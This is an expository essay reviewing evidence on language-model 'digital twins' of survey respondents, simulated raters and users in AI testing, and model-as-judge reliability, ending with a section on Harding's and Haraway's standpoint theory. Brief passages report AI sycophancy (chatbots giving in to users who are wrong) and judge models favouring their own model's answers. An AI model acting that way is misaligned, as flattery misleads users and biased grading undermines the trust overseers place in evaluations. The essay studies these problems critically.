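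The interviews sometimes contain the answers to survey questions. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely matched an interview question, but estimated that the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the scored questions. For about four in ten, the transcripts gave some basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Using this information is legitimate, but it means a twin should do best on subjects close to those the interview covered.

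An interview shorter than two hours may also be enough to build a twin. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

### What "85 percent accurate" means

Park and colleagues' early results became known for a figure of 85 percent. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, this is a relative accuracy, which means the twins' accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. Park and colleagues had asked participants the same questions again two weeks later, and in the current data they repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. A relative accuracy of 85 percent would then mean that the twins matched

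0.85 × 79.5 ≈ 67.6 percent of answers,

and got about one answer in three wrong.

It makes sense to adjust for people's inconsistency, but the resulting scale is easy to misread because useless predictions don't score zero. Guessing the most common answer to each question would match 59.3 percent of participants' answers. Dividing that by participants' own consistency, 79.5 percent, gives a relative accuracy of 75 percent. A more informative measure is how far a method gets from that 59.3 percent baseline toward participants' own consistency. For the 85 percent figure, this is (67.6 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 41 percent of the way.

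The table applies both measures to Park and colleagues' current results.

| Method | Answers matched | Relative accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics in the prompt | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview in the prompt | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys in the prompt | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

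On this evidence, the defenders are right that demographic labels carry little information. Predictions based on demographics are about one point more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and adding an interview gains nine more points. Interviews and surveys together cover two thirds of the distance, which is impressive for a method without access to anyone's answer to the question.

However, a program can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Suppose that everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time. Two answers from the same person will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a program that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90 percent of the time. Its relative accuracy would be 110 percent (90/82). A twin with a relative accuracy of 100 percent could therefore still miss predictable things about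 a person.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, the company working with Gallup, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Conventional statistics with the same information

Park and colleagues also predicted participants' answers without a language model. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that combines many small rules, on participants' demographics and survey answers. The trees matched 72.6 percent of answers, compared with 69.3 percent for the twins built from surveys alone, which had nearly the same information about each person.

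For each question, the trees were trained on answers from hundreds of other participants, which the twins did not have. With only 100 participants to train on, the trees matched 66.9 percent, and with 200 they matched 69.8 percent. So the survey-based twins did about as well as a conventional model trained on slightly fewer than 200 people's answers to the question. Not needing those answers is a big advantage when no one has asked the question before. A firm that already has a few hundred answers would do better with the trees, if survey data is all it has about each person.

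Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, made a similar comparison using a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight language models five demographic facts about each respondent and the person's answers to 28 questions. The models then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions, such as whether it would be good to have a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament.

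The best language model, Qwen3.5, matched 52.1 percent of answers. Predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 46.6 percent, and a regression using only demographics matched 47.0 percent. A random forest, a method based on decision trees, matched 58.3 percent using the demographics and the 28 answers. Ku and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5 reached roughly 90 percent of the forest's accuracy without any training examples. But predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 80 percent of the forest's accuracy, and Qwen3.5 closed a little under half of the gap between that method and the forest.

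The researchers call this test zero-shot because the models were given no examples of individuals answering the 14 questions. But the prompts included the population's overall answers to those questions, which a pollster with a new question would not have without running a survey.

Accuracy also varied by subject. The language models averaged 67 percent on which party would best improve welfare, slightly above the forest's 66. They averaged 23 percent, compared with the forest's 56, on where the respondent stood between independence and unification with China, the central divide in Taiwanese politics. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on a sensitive subject. But hedging would normally bunch answers in the middle, and two of the three models gave more varied answers here than real people did.

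### When the questions are new

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test of simulated twins, using the public dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. To create each twin, the team put one person's full set of answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

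The team measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the length of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins, which had each person's 500 answers, averaged 0.748. Simulated respondents with only demographics averaged 0.746, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. A prompt with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

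The twins distinguished between people somewhat better. Across participants, the average correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulations based on demographics alone. This can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins' answers rank the two people correctly. That could help a company looking for its most eager customers, though a correlation of 0.20 is weak.

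Peng and colleagues describe five distortions behind these results. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people themselves. The second is stereotyping, as the twins' answers were even closer to those of simulations based on demographics. The third is representation bias, as accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias, which includes the twins' answers expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. The fifth is hyper-rationality, as the twins' answers reflected facts that their human counterparts did not know and avoided some common errors of judgement.

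One result suggests that tests based on famous experiments are too easy. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably described in GPT-4.1's training data, but not in a new version.

*AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) is a September Science News article about these same findings, so it doesn't count as a second failed test.

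Park and colleagues' twins did so much better partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for personality, but they calculated it across each person's five traits. A model that rates nearly everyone as more conscientious than neurotic will score well on this measure even if it has little information about each person. Their demographic simulations reached 0.73, even though giving every participant the sample's average scores would have produced an average error no larger than theirs.

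This can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues' twins also matched exact answers clearly better than simulations based on demographics did. The choice of model may matter, although Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no improvement. The most likely reason is that Park and colleagues used a broad interview and some answers to a broad social survey to predict other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the original 500 questions had not covered.

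A smaller study had similar results. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who interviewed 54 people about subjects such as universal health care and public surveillance. The best model correctly inferred 78 percent of participants' current beliefs. The best score for predicting how they would respond if circumstances changed was 69 percent, while participants asked again two weeks later matched their own answers 86 percent of the time. Interview data raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the changed scenarios from 40 to 63 percent, but more rounds of interviewing lowered another model's score from 62 to 59 percent.

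On the health care questions, GPT-4o was only 49 percent accurate at predicting whether people's attitudes would change. When it correctly predicted a change, it was 89 percent accurate about the direction. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use twins to test a policy or an advertisement, since they usually want to know how many people will change their minds.

Verasight's experiments also show that extra facts don't reliably help. Morris and colleagues added voting records and each person's view of tariffs to their first, simple personas, and switched to a newer model. Predictions of how people would vote for Congress improved, predictions of presidential approval got worse, and those about immigration remained poor. In their later system, having the model reason step by step about each profile helped most, cutting the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving it current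 news made predictions worse on most questions because the simulated respondents' answers all moved towards the national picture in the briefing.

Morris and colleagues offer a good explanation for this. A regression learns from survey data how strongly each fact is related to the answer, and can give a useless fact almost no weight. A prompted language model has no such data to learn from, so the weight it gives a voting record or a news report depends on associations it learned from other text.

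### Training on people's answers

Further training, or fine-tuning, addresses that problem directly. Developers show the model many examples of people's answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely.

Some fine-tuned models predict how groups will answer, and others predict what individuals will choose. SubPOP, a dataset from Suh and colleagues (2025), pairs survey questions with the spread of answers in different American groups, so a model trained on it learns to predict what percentage of a group will give each answer. Suh and colleagues reported that this training improved predictions on surveys outside the training data. Binz and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by training Meta's Llama on people's choices in psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted new participants' choices better than established cognitive models did.

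Researchers disagree about how much Centaur learned about people in general. If a participant has picked the same slot machine five times in a row, a model can often predict the sixth choice by continuing the pattern. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their twins and found that it did worse than GPT. They suggest this may be due to the weaker Llama model underneath, the way they formatted the questions or the unfamiliar tasks. The result therefore doesn't settle what Centaur learned, but Centaur's success in laboratory tasks did not carry over to questions about hiring and privacy. A version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data did no better than the ordinary version.

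Park and colleagues had more success by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on participants' interviews, surveys and answers. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, above both the prompted Claude model and the decision trees. The rich data mattered too, since the model reached only 62.2 percent when trained with just each person's demographics.

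However, this model had already seen other participants answer the same questions. Its results show that fine-tuning can help predict new people's answers, for instance to fill in those that some participants skipped, but not that it can help predict answers to new questions. Kolluri and colleagues provide better evidence for predicting new questions, since their model improved on experiments absent from its training data, though these were not opinion surveys. Morris and colleagues object that for events nobody has yet asked about, developers would have to run a survey to get the training data, so the simulation would not spare them from running one.

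A fine-tuned model can also score well without being useful. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models made smaller errors than the prompted ones in the economic games by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone. The version trained with demographics appeared to remove 86 percent of the exaggeration in experimental effects, but its typical predicted effect was about zero. That is closer to the true size than an effect eight times too large, but it doesn't help a researcher find out which treatment works.

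### Which errors have shrunk?

Park and colleagues measured the distortions found in earlier studies and checked how far richer data reduced them. The table shows five of their measures, with results for Claude Opus 5.5 in the first two columns and for the fine-tuned Qwen model in the third.

| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Fine-tuned on both | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
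| Variation along the main dimension of opinion | 43% | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Excess of earnings-maximising choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt cut the first three errors by more than half, and fine-tuning cut them further. Some of the remaining error also appears in other kinds of models. The decision trees also gave too narrow a spread of answers (0.85) and put too much of the variation on the main dimension (20 percent). In Taiwan, Ku and colleagues' random forest produced less varied answers than two of the three language models.

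Richer data also reduced stereotyping. The demographic simulations agreed with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, on 75 percent of answers and with the actual person on 61 percent. Twins with interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation on 64 percent and with the actual person on 73 percent. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, about the same as the gap in those groups' own consistency. The accuracy gap by education also fell, but only about 24 participants had not finished high school, so this is weak evidence of how well twins represent people with the least education.

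The evidence on political bias is mixed. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer persona descriptions can push simulated answers in a progressive direction. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in their combined twins. Those twins were built from material that came from the people themselves, which may introduce less bias than adding biographical details to a demographic profile.

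Newer models are more accurate, but they don't gain more from the interviews. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, both with demographics alone and with interviews, so interviews still added roughly nine points. When given only demographics, Claude also produced answers that varied too little, an error that GPT-4o hardly made.

The exaggeration of experimental effects has shrunk but is still large without fine-tuning. A researcher who used the combined twins to plan a study would typically expect an effect nearly five times too big and recruit far too few people. The fine-tuned model did much better, but the five experiments are too few to show that it would do so elsewhere.

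Neither richer data nor fine-tuning corrected the simulations' errors in the economic games. No prompted simulation predicted participants' choices better than the average choice in each game did. Park and colleagues call the error hyper-rationality, a label that fits only some of the results. In the trust game, a player sends money to a stranger, the researchers triple it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Strangers returned enough that sending everything would have earned the sender the most, but the combined twins sent 52 percent of their money while people sent 68 percent, so the twins would have earned less than people.

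A simpler description is that the twins stayed close to the model's default. With no information about the player, Claude sent half its money in the trust game. In another game, it gave half to the common pot, while the twins gave 56 percent and people gave 74 percent. What people say about themselves in an interview may not be a good guide to what they do with money at stake. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of behaviour, such as how someone uses their computer, collected with their consent. This would demand much more of participants than the two-hour interview and first round of surveys and games, for which each participant was paid $60.

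## Can simulated raters and users replace people in testing AI systems?

AI developers rely on people to test how their systems behave. People label text as toxic or harmless so that developers can check their filters against the labels, and they rate a chatbot's replies for harm or quality. They also talk to the systems being tested, for example by making a vague request to see how a customer service bot handles it. A rater proxy can do the labelling and rating, and a simulated user can do the talking.

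Developers often give simulated raters and users much less information than a digital twin gets. A typical simulated rater receives the text to rate and some instructions, but no description of a rater.

### How many people is one model rating worth?

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for using language models in place of human raters. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, and compared the estimates with the ratings of at least 50 people from each group. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

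A few ratings give a poor estimate of a group's average. Suppose 60 percent of a group find a comment toxic. An estimate based on one member's yes or no would be 100 or 0 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging *k* ratings divides that error by *k*. A model whose estimate is off by 25 points has a squared error of about 0.06, the same as four raters (0.24 / 4). A project that can only afford four ratings per comment might as well use the model if it only needs the group's average. With 50 raters, the typical error falls to about 7 points, much lower than the model's.

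Models can also do well when raters follow a detailed scoring guide. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested this on students' answers to tasks about reasoning with online sources. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt increased agreement among the raters when it replaced one of the humans. Counting only the best of many combinations overstates how well the models would do in practice, because a school would have to choose a combination before seeing how it performed.

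Simulated raters may rank systems correctly but still miss safety problems. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 often agreed with human raters about which voice assistants did better, but recorded far fewer safety events.

### What a majority label leaves out

Researchers often check a simulated rater against a single label for each text, such as the majority's verdict. Suppose 100 people rate a message, and 20 of them belong to the group it targets. Sixteen of those 20 find it harmful, as do 4 of the other 80. In total, 20 raters find the message harmful and 80 find it harmless. Developers could record these ratings in several ways.

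| What developers record | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Harmless |
| Share of all raters | 20% find it harmful |
| Share within each group | 80% of the targeted group and 5% of everyone else find it harmful |

The majority label records only the verdict of the larger side. It omits how many people disagreed and who they were, so this message looks the same as one that all 100 people found harmless. A filter trained on the label would learn to let the message through.

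Suppose a rater proxy also outputs "harmless". It agrees with the label, and it would get a perfect score on a thousand messages like this one. A program that always printed "harmless" would get the same score, and so would a model that could have predicted the targeted group's 16 objections, if developers asked it only for one overall verdict. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the proxy represents the 20 people who objected. To test that, developers would have to compare its output with the targeted group's own ratings, including those of the four members who found the message harmless.

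Divides like this do occur. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity ratings to raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tested. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 ratings by nearly 1,500 people on tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness. Pei and Jurgens argue that on the more subjective tasks, differences between groups are valid differences in view and not mistakes.

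The objections can also go unheard when the raters are human. If a group makes up 2 percent of the rater pool and five people rate each message, about 90 percent of messages get no rating from that group (0.98⁵). A developer who replaces such a panel with a proxy therefore loses little of the group's input.

### Can a persona prompt bring the missing raters back?

An obvious fix is to tell the proxy to answer as a member of the targeted group. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that raters' recorded characteristics, which were mostly demographic but sometimes included attitudes, accounted for at most 10.6 percent of the variation in ratings across ten datasets. For POPQUORN, they accounted for 2.9 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 1.4 percent in politeness ratings. Such characteristics accounted for 72 percent of the variation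 in how people voted in the 2012 presidential election. Persona prompts that work for elections therefore give a model much less useful information for predicting ratings. When Hu and Collier tried them, the gains were modest and inconsistent, and GPT-4's predictions of toxicity ratings got slightly worse.

Group differences can still matter, because the regression behind these figures estimates only one average difference per group across all texts. Suppose the targeted group in the earlier example disagreed that sharply about one message in twenty and rated everything else as other people did. Group membership would then account for well under 1 percent of the variation by this method, even though the disagreement concerned the messages a harm filter is meant to catch.

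Persona prompts don't reliably recover such differences. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on POPQUORN and found that the models' ratings were closer to white raters' than to Black or Asian raters'. Naming a group in the prompt helped in some cases and hurt in others. GPT-3.5, for instance, got better at predicting which comments Black raters would find offensive but worse at predicting which emails they would find polite.

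Newer models have a similar problem. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate text on five-point scales, and compared the probability each model gave each point with the share of raters in each human group who chose it. Without a persona, the models came closest to white and college-educated raters. Telling post-trained models to answer as a Black rater moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters. The added error was equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the probability one step along the scale, and about 35 percent for Black women.

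Part of the reason is that the models exaggerated some group differences and invented others. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but naming them raised the post-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Models without post-training did better. On average, a persona brought their ratings closer to those of every group, which suggests that post-training is a source of the problem. Larger models responded to personas no better than smaller ones, although the largest had only 70 billion parameters and the test did not include the leading commercial models.

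These results seem to conflict with those of Amin and colleagues because the two teams asked models for different things. Amin and colleagues asked for an estimated percentage instead of a role-played answer, and compared it with a handful of human ratings. A model can estimate how many women find a comment toxic better than four raters can, and still predict poorly where women and men differ.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which comments would divide demographic groups. The best models were about as good as people at this for women and men. When the groups were men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.31 for people judging on behalf of their own group, but below 0.08 for several models. Having the models reason first sometimes made their estimates worse. For a comment that included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3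 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42 percent of them would find it toxic, when 89 percent did.

Training a model on real ratings may teach it little about how groups differ. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks, including judging the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little. Adding an ID number, which contains no information about the person, improved them much more. For raters absent from the training data, neither made any real difference.

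The demographic details had mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, because it identified them like an ID number. The model had learned how one particular Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree rates comments, rather than how Hispanic women in general do. Developers could use such a model to predict how their existing raters would label new texts, but not how new raters would, at least judging by this fairly small model.

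### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Many developers use τ-bench to test customer service agents, AI systems that can take actions such as changing a booking. One model plays the customer and follows an instruction, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this simulated customer and uses the company's tools. Software then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

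In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with them. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulated one often gave a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. About half of GPT-4o's messages were polite when it was playing the customer, compared with 15 percent of people's. Simulated customers also rated the agent generously afterwards. On how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by about half the length of the scale.

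The people in this study were acting from a script too, so some of their failures may come from misreading it. In a similar study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the user was mainly to blame in 62 percent of failed conversations with people and 40 percent of those with simulated users. Real customers also leave things out and misunderstand, and a company needs to know what its agent does when that happens, even if simulated users are arguably a cleaner test of the agent.

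Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users don't make every task easier. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which a GPT-4o agent's success with simulated users ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, for an average of 50. With American participants the agent averaged 45 percent, which looks like a good match. But on tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated users, it managed only 39 percent with people. On tasks where it never succeeded with simulated users, it managed 31 percent. (Some of this last gap is probably chance, since the researchers had run each task only five times.)

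The match also varied by dialect and age. The last column of the table is the average gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated users at each level of difficulty.

| American participants | Agent's success | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
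| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

A developer who tested only with simulated users would see a success rate of 50 percent and could not tell that the agent fails two thirds of the time with older speakers of African American Vernacular English. That group had only 22 members, so its figure is rough. The researchers recruited Black speakers of one dialect and white speakers of the other, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from that of race.

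The consequences could be worse in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When the chatbots received the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, and did worse than people using whatever they normally would at home. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Simulated patients got better results from the chatbots than people did, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. A company that had relied on simulated patients would have missed most of this failure, though the chatbots tested, which included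 GPT-4o, are now old.

An agent's pass rate alone doesn't show whether the simulated user behaved as it should. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent scored between 64 and 80 percent depending on which model played the user. The simulated users' most common fault was revealing information too early, but the agent's pass rate was only about 4 points lower, on average, in conversations where this happened.

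*ARGUS* (2026) reports that standard simulated users broke at least one of their rules in 48 to 61 percent of successful conversations, and calls these successes illusory. "Illusory" may be too strong, since the results from *UserProxyBench* suggest that the agent would often have succeeded anyway. But a conversation in which the user has already volunteered missing information can't show a developer whether the agent would have asked for it.

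Making simulated users more realistic is hard, and a lower score for the assistant doesn't prove that it has worked. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models trained on real users' messages that make assistants look much less capable, and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised in imitating users or people and also got success rates below the rate with human users, but this was because the models struggled to follow the task. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

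In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people had to pick which of two coding sessions involved a real user, and they chose the simulated one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This doesn't prove that simulated users can replace real ones, because a message can look human and still come at a point where few people would send it.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had current models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6-luna pushed back after 27.1 percent of each.

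The simulated user's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then restated the argument, but the simulated user, playing the same person, explained why it failed.

The simulator in this study was more argumentative than people, whereas those in customer service tests were too agreeable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 adjusted to challenges much as people did, but afterwards pushed back about twice as often as people. This matters for tests of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give in to users who are wrong, because a simulated user that objects mainly when the chatbot has made a mistake rarely pressures it to abandon a correct answer.

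### When models grade models

Huang used a GPT model to label which messages counted as pushback, including those written by GPT simulators. By these labels, the main simulator reacted less to challenges than real users did. Labels from a second model also showed a gap, but labels from a third showed almost no difference. No person labelled the messages by the study's own definition, so it is hard to say which model's labels were right.

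Models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Suppose two judges label replies "harmful" or "harmless", and each is wrong about 20 percent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68 percent of replies (0.8² + 0.2²). If they are wrong about the same replies, they agree on all of them, although neither is any more accurate. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that agreement between a judge and another model does not automatically count as independent verification.

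Researchers sometimes treat agreement between models as evidence that a model is a reliable rater. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge and measured its agreement with other raters using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.68 with human raters, 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper presents the agreement between models as further evidence that GPT-5 is reliable and unbiased. But shared errors would also make the models agree more with each other than with people. Inconsistent human raters could produce the same pattern, so these scores don't show which explanation is right, but only the 0.68 is evidence of how well GPT-5 stands in for people.

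Judges may also favour their own model's answers. This is hard to measure because those answers might simply be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same medical answer. Across 13,760 judgments, judges systematically ranked their own model's answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does not solve this, since the preference was slightly weaker when judges could see them.

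A developer could easily use one family of models to play the customer, run the agent and grade the conversation. If those models all treat a long, polite message with an order number as normal, the test won't show that most customers write differently. Adding graders built on other companies' models helps only where those models make different mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a subset of the tasks and checking whether the main conclusions still hold. For ratings of harm, developers would have to recruit deliberately from the targeted group, because a random sample would include too few of its members. If the group makes up 2 percent of the population, 100 randomly chosen raters would include about two of them.

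## What do Harding and Haraway claim about knowledge and social position?

The tests described so far compare simulated answers with people's answers to the same questions, but they don't examine the questions themselves. Sandra Harding, an American philosopher of science, and Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, wanted to know where researchers' questions come from and why a whole field can overlook the same thing. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminist researchers with openly political aims found errors in biology and social science that supposedly neutral colleagues had missed. One was the theory that only "Man the Hunter" made important contributions to early human history. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Harding asked how politically motivated researchers could produce less distorted results than people who tried to keep politics out of their work.

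In her standpoint theory, Harding argues that people's position in relations of power affects what they notice, and that research starting from the lives of people with little power can expose mistakes that more powerful people share.

### Where the theory came from

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces standpoint theory to Hegel's account of a master and a slave, in which the slave gains self-awareness through work and struggle. Later thinkers concluded that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's position than from the master's. Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács applied this to industrial workers. A factory owner may see a wage as a fair price that both sides freely agreed to, while a worker who knows what the goods sell for has a reason to ask where the rest of the money goes. Lukács also argued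 that class consciousness, meaning a class's understanding of its situation, is neither the sum nor the average of what its individual members think.

In the 1970s several feminists independently began to adapt this argument. Nancy Hartsock's *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983, reprinted 2020) starts from the division of labour between the sexes instead of the one between workers and owners. Women did most of the work of raising children and running households, and Hartsock argued that a critical account of society could begin from that work.

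The sociologist Dorothy Smith made a related argument about her own discipline. As Harding explains it, women's care for bodies, homes and workplaces frees men in ruling groups to spend their time on abstract ideas. The better women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work. They may come to see it as natural, for instance as an instinct for looking after others. A sociologist who starts from the housework can ask why it falls mostly to women and how that affects the economy.

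Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, extended the theory to race. She used the term "outsiders within" for Black women who worked as servants in white households and for Black women in universities. They could see from the inside how a powerful institution worked, without taking all of its assumptions for granted.

### The theory's three claims

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides standpoint theory into three claims.

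The situated knowledge thesis is that people's social location, meaning their place in relations of power such as gender, race, class and disability, affects what they come to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user at the same spot sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. The stairs are there for both of them, so the example doesn't imply that each has a separate truth, but only the wheelchair user has a pressing reason to notice the missing ramp.

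According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint is a critical understanding that a group has to work for by reflecting together on its social location. The wheelchair user who is annoyed by one building has a perspective on it. Disabled activists achieved a standpoint when they compared many such experiences and concluded that the design of buildings often excludes them more than their bodies do. Two people with the same social location may therefore not share a standpoint. The philosopher Kristen Intemann, whom Toole quotes, adds that achieving one requires scrutinizing how power limits knowledge in the particular context.

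The advantage thesis is that marginalised people are better placed to answer some questions. In one version the advantage comes from their social location, and in the other it comes from the standpoints that groups develop from their lives. Toole points out that philosophers have often failed to distinguish the two. She explains what an advantage is with the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If both have read the bill and are equally good at arithmetic, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. If one friend only guessed at the total, or has drunk too much wine, the other is better placed. Toole therefore says that someone has an epistemic advantage if she has more relevant evidence or is better at reasoning from it. This definition needs a qualification, because the friend who read the bill may also be the one who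 drank the wine. More evidence gives someone an advantage only if her reasoning is not much worse.

An advantage on one question may not carry over to another. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, gives the example of factory workers in northern Mexico. They know in detail how managers get more work out of them, but they may know much less about the movements of capital that brought the factory from West Virginia and could take it to Indonesia.

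### How women came to name sexual harassment

In 1974 Cornell University hired the activist Lin Farley to teach a class on women and work, as Blakemore recounts for History.com. Farley held a consciousness-raising session, in which members of a group compare their experiences and look for what they have in common, and asked her female students about jobs they had held. Farley later recalled, in The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?*, that every one of them had lost or been forced to leave a job after rejecting a boss's sexual advances.

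Carmita Wood, an administrator in Cornell's physics department, then came to Farley about her own boss. The Nation's *Sexual Harassment Law Was Shaped by the Battles of Black Women* describes how he would pin her against her desk with his body and tell her how aroused he was. The stress made her ill. She asked for a transfer and didn't get one, so she resigned and applied for unemployment benefits. The authorities refused, saying she had left "voluntarily" and for "personal reasons".

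The description was accurate in a narrow sense, since Wood had resigned and no one had dismissed her. But it put her in the same category as someone who leaves a job to move house, so a researcher who counted such decisions would have learned nothing about how bosses behaved.

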